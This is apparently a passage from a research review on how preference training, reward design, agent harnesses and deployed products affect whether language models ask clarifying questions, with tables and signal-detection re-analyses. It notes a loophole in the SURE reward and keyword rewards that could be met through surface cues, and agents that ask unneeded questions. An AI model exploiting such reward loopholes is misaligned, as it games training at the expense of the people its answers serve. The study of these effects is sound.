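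In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters in ordinary preference training favour complete but presumptuous answers, though they didn't measure how often this happens.

An early study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), had models write the helper's next message in emotional support conversations, and compared a version of Mistral before and after DPO. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, against 27.9% for human helpers. But a follow-up such as "Are you happy about the new position?" keeps a conversation going, and the helper doesn't need the answer to understand what the other person said. Clarifying questions, counted separately, went from 0.5% to 0.9%. Both figures are too low to show a change in either direction, so the study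 doesn't show that DPO reduced clarifying questions. It is now mostly of historical interest, for making the suspicion that preference training reduces them well known.

### Labels set after the next turn

Zhang and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps the DPO loss but changes the labels. They used short factual questions such as "Who is the highest paid football player?", which GPT-4 answered with soccer players and Gemini with an American football quarterback. Each accepted answer in the dataset stood for one user. The model produced six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave a final answer. They scored each clarifying question or direct answer by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The higher score won each comparison, and a direct answer won ties with a clarifying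 question.

The tie-break removes questions that change nothing but barely penalizes the others, so the labels set *c*, in the earlier notation, just above zero. If nine of the ten users mean revenue and one means profit, the question is labeled as better because it serves one more user than the list does, even though it interrupts nine people to help one.

Zhang and colleagues compared these labels with single-turn ones by using an existing reward model (a model that scores replies as raters would) trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. All the versions in the table ask a question every time. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the accepted ones.

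| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sample questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO with next-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The next-turn labels clearly identified better questions. But both versions always ask, so the comparison can't show whether single-turn labels make a model ask less. It also doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the next-turn labels used the accepted answers, which the reward model didn't have.

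Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with clarification. For Llama 2, next-turn labels raised the score by 7.3 points on questions with a single accepted answer and by only 2.5 points on ambiguous ones. One published example suggests that the simulated user can reveal part of the answer. Asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, the model replied by asking which individual or organization had won it. The simulated user, who had the accepted answer, said "The individuals who won". This revealed that there was more than one winner, and the model then named both. Under these labels, the model's question counts as successful, although a real user would have wondered why the assistant was repeating the question.

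A second version could either ask or answer. DPO with next-turn labels raised its asking rate from 12% to 56% of questions for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. But its decisions to ask were only weakly related to human ambiguity labels. For Llama 2, they matched the labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often at random. The published rates imply that Llama 2 asked for clarification on roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones, a *d*′ of about 0.13.

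Zhang and colleagues reasonably reply that they trained the model to ask when asking helps, which isn't the same as asking when a question is ambiguous. Asking doesn't help if the model can't use the user's answer. Consistent with this, a comparison system trained directly on the ambiguity labels matched them better, at 59.0%, but gave slightly worse final answers. The trained model was also somewhat better than chance at choosing to answer when a question was clear and its own answer was right (61.9% against 55.4%). Still, its final answers scored only 24.3, against 23.4 with random timing. The training taught the model to ask much more often, but only a little about when to ask. The paper doesn't report the match with human labels before DPO, so it is unclear whether the model became better or worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, or didn't change.

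Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, changed what the DPO loss compares. Their model held ten conversations with a simulated user about each task, such as recommending books to a reader whose tastes it didn't know. They used the questions from the best conversation as the preferred response (*w*) and those from the worst as the rejected one (*l*). They report a 9.32% improvement on tasks of this kind, but every task rewards some questioning, so the result doesn't show whether the model avoids unnecessary questions when a request is clear. It does show that the DPO loss doesn't inherently discourage questions, since its effect depends on the comparisons trainers supply.

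### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately. Models that reason at length are often trained with a simple reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A clarifying question then scores 0, the same as a wrong guess, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. The threshold *c*/*L* is 1, so a model maximizing this reward should never ask. This does no harm while every training problem is answerable, but the model may keep guessing when it meets a problem that isn't.

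*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested for that habit with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one, the model has to work out a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. The results count clarifying questions together with all other forms of abstention.

One study compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, where their training had raised accuracy. Both learned mainly by imitating reasoning written by stronger models, so the 24% drop doesn't directly measure the effect of a reward.

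A more direct comparison used Tülu 3, whose developers published the model after each stage of its training. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly rose during the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate good replies, and during the second, which is preference training with DPO. It fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct results. Abstention on questions with missing context, however, had already dropped sharply in the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions. The rise during DPO fits poorly with the idea that preference training generally pushes models towards confident answers, although clarifying questions could have fallen while other kinds of abstention rose.

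The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. This written doubt is a poor measure of how unsure a model was about the particular problem, so it is weak evidence that the models detected missing information but no longer acted on it. When Kirichenko and colleagues also counted doubt in the reasoning as abstention, the models abstained on more of the answerable questions too. The developers of one of the models had also explicitly encouraged it to second-guess itself.

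### Rewards for stopping when something is missing

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six pairs of models, each with an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. The instruction-tuned versions did better on unanswerable problems than on answerable ones, and the reasoning versions did the opposite. These results also cover abstention in any form. The comparison doesn't report how often the instruction-tuned models abstained on answerable problems, so their success on unanswerable ones might partly come from abstaining more readily on everything.

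The study also recruited 126 people online as a human baseline and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six problems, pressed a button for "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and then typed either an answer or what was missing. There was a 96% posterior probability that people recognised unanswerable problems better than chance, and they took about as long over these as over answerable ones. The reasoning models abstained less accurately than people, and their reasoning on unanswerable problems was at least as long as on answerable ones.

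The human advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the participants had seen an example of each kind of problem and had a button for the unanswerable ones. The models wrote free text, though their prompt did warn that information might be missing. Like other forced-choice tests, the study also doesn't show whether people would point out missing information unprompted.

On unanswerable problems, the models' reasoning typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter, then carried on. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward, called SURE, to make them stop:

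reward = 0.5 + 0.5·*acc* − 0.5·(*n* − *k*)/*n*

The term *acc* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions something is missing. If that mention appears in sentence 10 and the model abstains correctly after 40 sentences, the reward is 0.625. If the model stops after 12 sentences instead, the reward is about 0.92. A wrong guess after the same 40 sentences receives 0.125.

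The reward has a loophole, because a wrong guess earns more if the reasoning never mentions what is missing. The last term is then zero, and the guess earns 0.5. A correct abstention always earns more than 0.5, which may be why the loophole did no visible damage.

SURE raised abstention on unanswerable problems in three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The paper's abstract gives the average gain as 14.7%, while its results section gives 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 3 points and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

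Stopping early explains little of the increase in abstention, since a plain reward for accuracy, with no penalty for length, raised it at least as much. On the parts of AbstentionBench that don't involve opinions or false premises, the three smaller models abstained on 69% of unanswerable questions before training, 77% after SURE and 85% after the plain reward. The increase probably came from the training set, in which about 60% of the problems were unanswerable and a correct abstention earned the full reward. A reward for correct answers can therefore raise or lower abstention, depending on whether the training problems include any where abstaining is correct.

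SURE reveals more about what changed in the models' reasoning. In the three smaller models, the first mention of missing information came at about the same point before and after training, but the trained models acted on it more often. This is decent evidence that noticing a gap was only weakly linked to abstaining before training, at least under a prompt that told the models to look for gaps.

### Refusing and clarifying can change separately

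A model can get better at recognising unanswerable questions without telling the user what it needs. *Abstain-R1* (2026), by Zhai, Liang and Kang, scores refusal and clarification separately. Qwen2.5 7B refused 47.2% of unanswerable questions but gave a satisfactory clarification for only 2.3%. With examples in the prompt, it refused 45.9% and gave a satisfactory clarification for 36.7%. Counting only refusals would have missed this change. These clarifications are closer to asking than "I don't know" is, but they come after a refusal and needn't be questions.

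The same researchers varied the penalty for refusing answerable questions. The model refused and clarified most on unanswerable questions when there was no penalty, but it also wrongly refused many answerable ones. A 1-point penalty reduced the wrong refusals and kept performance on unanswerable questions strong. A trainer can therefore change the model's threshold for abstaining by adjusting one number in the reward. However, the 1-point penalty gave better answers and fewer wrong refusals than the half-point penalty, so the effect wasn't a simple shift from caution to boldness.

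### Rewards for asking

Training can also reward questions directly. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the questions that made a good personalised reply most likely, such as asking about diet before suggesting a pasta recipe. They warn that a model trained this way may forget how to answer and always ask. To prevent this, they also trained it on its own earlier final answers. A judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

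In *When and What to Ask* (2026), Zhao, Fang and Cheng set the rewards by hand. While information is still missing, the model loses 2 points for answering and 0.8 for asking a question that targets none of the missing items. It gains 0.8 for asking about some of them and 1 for asking about all of them. Because answering is always penalized at these turns, the scheme can teach a model when to ask only if training also includes turns where answering is right.

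Some rewards depend on how a question is worded. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, bases part of its reward on keywords and sentence patterns. If the missing context is cultural, a question can get credit for containing a word such as "country", "law" or "tradition", and short forms such as "which type?" also count. Although the keywords fit the kind of context that is missing, a model could earn this part of the reward by learning which word goes with which kind of picture, without estimating what it doesn't know, and training would then have created a surface cue.

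*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), by Berant, Chen and colleagues, has the most interesting design for studying instability. They trained a model under many different penalties so that it would learn to adjust its behaviour to each. Its average reward improved at every penalty setting. On AmbigQA, the prompted version had overused questions and lists of several answers. The trained version answered directly more often and asked a larger share of its questions about ambiguous requests. Its asking rate was meant to change with the penalties, and it was still sensitive to ambiguity.

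### Whether trained asking transfers

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) is one of the few studies here that report how often a model asks for clarification on both clear and ambiguous requests, before and after training. Its method, CIGAsk, trains Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for an operating loss without giving the year, when the table lists one for 2018 and one for 2019.

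CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The timing reward gives 0.3 points for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask in that case or for asking when the question is clear. The usefulness reward is higher if the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, which a frozen copy of the model estimates with and without the reply.

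The table gives asking rates in percent on the financial test questions. The *d*′ values are calculated from those rates.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Ambiguous | Clear | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that offers the choice, no training | 32.9 | 41.0 | −0.2 |
| Imitation of sample conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 | undefined |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct answers and usefulness | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
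| Correct answers and timing | 76.3 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| All three rewards | 87.3 | 26.0 | 1.8 |

Adding the timing reward to the other two made the model more likely to ask and also better at telling the two kinds of question apart, raising *d*′ from 0.8 to 1.8. Training can therefore change discrimination, which changing the prompt seldom did.

The final model still often asks for clarification. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, the model asks for clarification on about 36% of all questions, and about six in ten of those requests are unnecessary.

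Li and colleagues trained each version once, so differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps. The same training method gave quite different results on other starting models. For example, Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. The results also depended on the simulated user. When a small model played this role, its answers matched the intended meaning in one of eight cases the researchers checked, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. This fits the earlier rule that unreliable answers raise the threshold for asking.

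The researchers tested whether asking carried over to unfamiliar material by giving the trained Qwen model 500 general-knowledge questions each from TriviaQA and NQ Open, with no tables or passages. The model asked a question in 5.6% of TriviaQA cases and 9.4% of NQ Open cases. The researchers interpreted these low rates as restraint and concluded that the model's selectivity had transferred.

The rates alone can't support that. Neither test separates clear questions from ambiguous ones, so neither can show how many clarifying questions the model missed or asked unnecessarily. The NQ Open result gives some reason to suspect the opposite. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AmbigQA annotators judged about 56% of NQ Open questions to be ambiguous. If the 500 questions were typical, around 280 were ambiguous, and the model's 47 clarifying questions could have covered at most 17% of them.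 In its training domain, the model had asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions.

Some of the ambiguities the annotators found are fussy, so a sensible assistant wouldn't ask about all 280. The questions the model did ask were mostly reasonable. Given "who won oscar for best director this month", for example, it asked which year the user meant. But a model trained on financial tables with several years in them would also learn to ask for a year, so this one may have learned to spot a missing year or period rather than missing information in general. One could test this with requests that leave out something its training never involved, such as a budget or a file name, alongside complete versions of the same requests.

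There is also no figure for how often the untrained model asked for clarification on TriviaQA and NQ Open with the same prompt, so the 5.6% and 9.4% could be a rise, a fall or no change.

### Questions that fit every request

A model trained to ask for clarification at the right time can still ask about the wrong details. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write questions about underspecified software issues before a separate agent began to code. The model first imitated 3,000 sets of sample questions. After this stage, it often asked for details already in the issue, and it relied on fixed templates, such as broad requests for version numbers or steps to reproduce the bug.

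Template questions are a problem for any claim that a model's asking depends on its uncertainty. A model that asks for the version number whenever it gets a bug report will sometimes ask for what is missing, but it would have asked the same question if something else had been missing.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the average of four scores as the reward. The first score penalized questions that the issue already answered. The second penalized questions that resembled others in the same set or questions about other issues, and was meant to stop the model from using templates. The third penalized questions that the full issue didn't answer. It couldn't prevent templates, because users can nearly always answer a stock question such as which version they are using. The fourth rewarded questions about information that had proved useful to the coding agent, especially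 error messages. A set that did badly enough on one score got nothing for the later ones.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 test issues with no questions, 24.2% with questions from the model after the imitation stage, and 36.8% with questions from the fully trained model. It solved 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, which asked 5.1 per issue compared with the trained model's 3.0. Of the trained model's questions, 26.4% were about error messages, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

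The value of the score against templates is uncertain, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues report no version trained without it. Removing the score for answerable questions cut success to 24.4%, and removing the score for useful information cut it to 32.0%. In one of their examples, the trained model's questions are more specific than GPT-5 nano's, but one of the trained model's three questions asks for the relevant software versions, which would suit almost any bug report.

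All of the test issues had something missing, so the study doesn't measure whether the model asks unneeded questions about complete issues. A simple extension would be to remove a different detail from the same issue each time and check whether the model's questions change to match, which templated questions would not do.

### Absent, weakened or restored

Suppose a model asks for clarification on about 60% of underspecified requests, then on 5% after a round of training with one reward, then on 60% again after a round with another. A change in how uncertain the model must be before it asks, or reliance on a surface cue, could produce these figures, so they don't show that the first round broke the link between uncertainty and asking or that the second repaired it.

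Asking rates on matching clear requests would at least show whether discrimination returned along with the questions. Each existing study has only part of the necessary data. Tülu 3 has saved versions from several stages, but its published results cover abstention as a whole. Zhang and colleagues report asking rates before and after training, but discrimination only afterward. CIGAsk has both measures, but its model asked no questions at the imitation stage, so the results can't show whether a link was absent or had no chance to appear.

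The untrained CIGAsk model gives better evidence, because it often asked for clarification under the prompt, and did so slightly more for clear questions than ambiguous ones. If there was already a link between ambiguity and asking, this prompt didn't reveal it. The later *d*′ of 1.8 looks more like new learning than the repair of an existing link, especially since training with the timing reward gave the model information about which questions counted as ambiguous. But the starting model's developers had already trained it in several rounds, one of which could have removed an earlier link.

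The speed of learning might help to separate the cases. Researchers could train one copy of a model to ask when information is missing, and another to ask according to an unrelated rule that is about as hard to learn. If the first copy needed far fewer examples and also asked about kinds of gap that it hadn't seen in training, it was probably building on something the model already had. This would show only that the model could already recognize when a request lacked information, since that ability would speed up learning whether or not the model had ever used it to decide when to ask.

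## Agent software and deployed products

To measure how much the harness alone affects clarification-seeking, Huang and colleagues ran the same five models in each of four harnesses for AM-Bench. They used 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had a complete version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

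The asking rate in the table is the percentage of runs on the underspecified versions in which the agent asked for information or permission it needed.

| | Codex | NanoBot | OpenClaw | NullClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 47.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
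| Average | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 26.6 |

The harness averages vary more than the model averages only because of one harness, NullClaw, which accounts for 98.9% of the variance between harnesses. With NullClaw included, the standard deviation is 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Without it, the figures are 0.9 and 2.7.

The 0.9-point figure is misleading too, because averaging over five models hides opposite effects. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked more than four times as often in NanoBot as in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked twice as often in OpenClaw as in NanoBot. Each cell in the table covers 864 runs, so differences this large are unlikely to be noise. NullClaw's effect also depends on the model. The DeepSeek and GLM models asked in 32% to 47% of runs in NullClaw, compared with an average of 8% to 10% in the other harnesses, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked slightly less often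 in NullClaw than it did on average in the others.

The experiment doesn't show what NullClaw does differently. The researchers turned off NullClaw's memory and confined it to the task's workspace and to permitted Python commands. They let Codex bypass approvals and its usual restrictions. An agent that hits a restriction may ask for permission, which counts as a question here. This might explain why agents in NullClaw also asked 6.3 points more often on complete tasks.

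On underspecified tasks, the gap between NullClaw and the other harnesses was 17.0 points. These two gaps could arise if agents in NullClaw had a lower threshold for asking but were no better or worse at telling underspecified tasks from complete ones. For example, if agents in the other harnesses asked on 2% of complete tasks, those in NullClaw asked on about 8%, and *d*′, which measures this ability, would be roughly 0.75 for both. If the rate in the other harnesses was 1%, their discrimination would be somewhat better than NullClaw's, and if it was 4%, somewhat worse.

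Among the underspecified tasks, agents were hardly better than chance at asking when an answer would have helped. Huang and colleagues estimated how many failed runs would have succeeded with complete information. Agents that asked at random would ask at the same rate in these recoverable failures as in all runs. In NullClaw, agents asked in 28.1% of recoverable failures and 26.6% of all runs. In Codex, the figures were 12.6% and 10.7%. Even this small difference may be artificial, because nobody answered the questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed.

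### Questions about goals, context and constraints

Agents asked for clarification most often when the goal was missing, in 31.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% when it was ambiguous. For context, such as which data source to trust, they asked in 15.6% of runs when it was missing and 11.7% when it was ambiguous. These results support the suggestion by Pu and colleagues that a deleted detail is easier to notice than a vague one. Constraints were an exception, as agents asked in 4.9% of runs when a constraint was missing and 5.8% when it was ambiguous.

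Agents finished about as many tasks with missing constraints as with complete instructions, but broke at least one of the intended rules in 95.3% of runs. This figure may overstate how often agents failed to ask when they should have, because some tasks gave them little reason for doubt. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids opening a validation packet, which the tool's description says contains protected credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful, so an agent that opens the packet is following the request it received.

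In the ambiguous version of the same task, the request forbids retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the packet as a normal part of the submission. Asking would be more reasonable here, but the agent would still have to suspect that the description is misleading. Agents may therefore rarely ask about constraints because they aren't uncertain, in which case lowering the threshold for asking wouldn't help much. Huang and colleagues sensibly advise users to state permissions and prohibitions first.

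An agent can also stop working without asking. In 112 runs with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 running in Codex broke no rules but didn't finish. It asked a question in 55 of those runs and didn't ask one in the other 57.

### How a harness can change asking

A harness usually adds its own instructions to the user's request. Pu and colleagues told their agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, which makes mistakes seem serious. They also told the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they should use the `ask_user` tool to get it. The study therefore measured asking rates, which reach 97% for GPT-5.2 on one set of tasks, under strong encouragement to ask.

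They also added notes about the user to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it 300 times with each note. The agent asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting in a live session to answer, 241 when told the user was available but working on other things, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 186 without a note. It averaged 0.99 questions per run in the live session on tasks that agents always failed without the missing information, and 0.22 with the busy executive on tasks where agents reliably worked out the missing information.

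The notes seem to have changed how readily the model asked questions, while leaving it some ability to tell which ones were useful. Compared with having no way to ask, asking questions raised the average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the live session and by 16.7 points with the busy executive. If the executive note had made the model drop questions at random, the gain should have fallen to about 12 points. But with only 100 distinct tasks, the gap between 12 and 16.7 points could be chance.

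When the harness provides a tool for asking, such as `ask_user`, the agent can get an answer and carry on. Without one, it may have to write the question as its final message, which ends the run with the work unfinished. The models in Ambig-SWE almost never asked unless the prompt mentioned questions, so a tool may also make an agent more likely to ask by signaling that it can. To measure the tool's effect, a study would have to add or remove it while keeping the other instructions the same.

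Models with a tool for asking users questions can ask at different rates in different settings. With `ask_user` available, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on simulated office work and 11% of runs on programming tasks. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro were 18% and 12%. The office and programming tasks ran in different harnesses, so the differences could come from the software, the work or both.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have needed few answers on the programming tasks. Without the tool, it solved 45% of the tasks that Pu and colleagues classed as impossible without the missing information, while GPT-5.2 solved none. The same request in the same harness can therefore require a question from one model but not from another.

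A harness can also impose a working routine. Pu and colleagues compared four routines for GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. The agent asked questions most often, in 80% of runs, when it had to write an explicit plan before acting. Pu and colleagues suggest that planning reveals more uncertainty, but the extra questions were mostly about tasks where the agent could work out the missing information itself.

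| Share of runs with a question (%) | Usual routine | Explicit plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents always failed without the information | 74 | 77 |
| Results varied | 73 | 79 |
| Agents reliably worked it out | 58 | 88 |

If questions in the bottom row count as unneeded, *d*′ falls from about 0.4 to −0.4. The bottom row covers only 15 altered tasks with three runs each, so the exact rates are unreliable. The study also reports two different asking rates for GPT-5.2 with its usual routine, 87% and 73%, alongside identical task scores. That unexplained gap is larger than the overall difference between any two routines. Still, these figures don't support the idea that planning made the agent better at deciding when to ask.

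The context a harness keeps can change how uncertain the model is, just as a line in the system prompt can. For example, a harness that shortens a long conversation might delete the user's definition of "top customers". The model may then guess, or it may ask again, which annoys the user even though the model is uncertain. None of the experiments here varied only the context kept, though a simple test would be to delete the definition in half the runs.

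Finally, asking only makes sense if somebody might reply. If a reply comes with probability *r*, and the agent must otherwise act on its best guess, the threshold for asking rises from *c*/*L* to *c*/(*rL*). In the earlier example with ten requests, where *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, a 40% chance of a reply raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 and cuts the number of worthwhile questions from seven to four.

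Nobody answered the models' questions in AM-Bench, and Codex ran in its non-interactive mode. If the models detected that no one was there to answer, some of the low asking rates may reflect sensible restraint. This wouldn't explain why the same DeepSeek model asked in 3.0% of runs in one harness and 47.3% in another, unless the harnesses gave it different cues about whether a person was there.

### A separate check for missing information

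Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, changed the harness to improve clarification-seeking by assigning the detection of missing information and the writing of code to separate agents. This system solved 69.4% of underspecified versions of SWE-Bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the OpenHands harness.

This suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when useful information was missing but didn't act on it while coding alone. But a second agent also rereads the issue and uses more computation, either of which might help by itself. A fairer comparison would include a second agent that reviews the issue without looking for missing information.

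The same researchers describe the system's uncertainty as well calibrated because it asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This pattern doesn't establish calibration, since a complex issue may contain everything a programmer needs and a simple one may omit its only important detail. Showing calibration would require comparing the system's questions on complete and incomplete versions of equally complex issues.

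*CONTRA* (2026) introduces a newer method that searches broadly for possible questions and then filters out unnecessary ones. It reports that the approach in *Ask or Assume?* often misses necessary questions. The paper tests both methods on ClarifyCodeBench, allowing each five questions, with coding agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CONTRA had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same underlying model, so the software can affect which questions a model asks as well as how many.

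### Questions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, according to a summary of the study by the software vendor Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

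Anthropic suggests that the increase shows some calibration. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the result may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any code.

The increase could occur even if the questions had nothing to do with uncertainty. Complex tasks involve more decisions, and each is an opportunity to ask. An agent that asked at random after 2% of its decisions would ask at least once in about 8% of turns with four decisions and about 17% of turns with nine. A better test would compare tasks that require the same number of decisions but leave different amounts for the agent to guess.

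The reasons for stopping also matter. Claude sorted a sample of its own stops, and the most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops (%) |
|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35 |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13 |
| Requesting missing credentials or access | 12 |
| Getting approval before acting | 11 |

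Only 13% of Claude's stops were clearly about something the user had left out of the request. A choice between approaches may also depend on what the user wants, but it may be a technical decision that Claude could have made itself. Complex tasks need more passwords, test results and approvals, so they could produce more stops even if the request were clear.

Interactive sessions are also a selected sample, because they mostly involve people who chose to work where the agent could consult them and leave out automated jobs in which nobody was available. Users also give Claude more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. If experienced users bring harder tasks, a comparison of simple and complex work also compares different people with different settings. A sample of 500,000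 sessions makes the rates precise but doesn't remove this problem.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% came from Claude Code, which asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. Users interrupted it more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, whereas Anthropic found the reverse for complex tasks.

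Much of the difference may come from what the studies counted. The 16.4% figure applies only to the most complex tasks, while the 3% figure covers all turns, including many short ones. Baumann and colleagues illustrate Claude's requests for clarification with the `AskUserQuestion` tool. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text. Their sample is also unusual, because about 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging software, and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are missing. The gap between 3% and 16.4% is therefore weak evidence that Claude's behaviour changed.

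Users in *SWE-chat* also corrected, rejected or reported problems with the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Some of these responses supplied information that Claude could have asked for, but others reported ordinary bugs, so counting them all as missed questions would greatly exaggerate how often Claude should have asked.

Users make some corrections before the agent writes any code. The step that ends Plan Mode makes up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users often seem to read the proposed plan and redirect the agent immediately. Showing a plan can let users correct a product's assumptions without being asked a question, so a low asking rate doesn't necessarily mean that the product ignores what they want.

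### When developers want a model to ask

Some differences between products are deliberate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how the company's models should behave, included an "interactive" setting. It was on by default, and the model was then meant to write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. A developer who wanted text for another program to read could turn it off. A model that asked many more clarifying questions with the setting on would have been following its design.

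Later versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treated asking clarifying questions as an overridable default. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists asking them "when appropriate" among the guidelines, along with serving the different needs of chat and automated use. Users and developers can override most guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

For agents, the advice depends more on the possible harm. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

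Anthropic gives simpler guidance in its usage study. The company says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. The two companies' positions may not differ much in practice, since almost every request is ambiguous in some minor way and Claude doesn't ask about all of them.

None of this guidance specifies how often an agent should ask, so a rate of 3% or 16.4% of turns can't be judged right or wrong by itself. The guidance does imply some testable differences. Given equally vague requests, an agent should ask more often before deleting files than before creating a draft, and more often when a person is present than during an overnight job.

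The differences in AM-Bench are harder to defend as good design, because the harnesses ran the same tasks with the same time limit and nobody to answer questions. NullClaw's tighter restrictions may justify some requests for permission, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol asked twice as often in OpenClaw as in NanoBot. A developer could test this by giving OpenClaw and NanoBot the same restrictions and the same instructions about asking questions, then checking whether the gap remains on both fully specified and underspecified tasks.

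## Asking compared with measured uncertainty

A model can be sure about an incomplete request or unsure about a complete one. Llama 3.1 70B may have asked about complete bug reports as often as about shortened ones because it was unsure about both. Checking this requires measuring the model's uncertainty on the same reports it could ask about.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to give it the same request several times, without letting it ask for clarification, and count how often its answers agree. If it ranks customers by revenue in four of five runs, the agreement is 80%. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) instead collect answers from several models and group those with the same meaning. This measures how much the models disagree about a request, which isn't quite the same as how unsure any one of them is.

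Entropy turns the spread of answers into a single number:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share or probability of each option. If a model ranks by revenue half the time and by orders half the time, *H* is 0.69. If the split is 90–10, *H* is 0.33, and if the model always picks revenue, *H* is 0. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.4 for the 90–10 split.

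A second method reads the probability the model gives to each possible answer just before it writes one, but many companies don't reveal these probabilities for their models. The third method has the model state its confidence, or a probability for each possible answer, so it works with any model.

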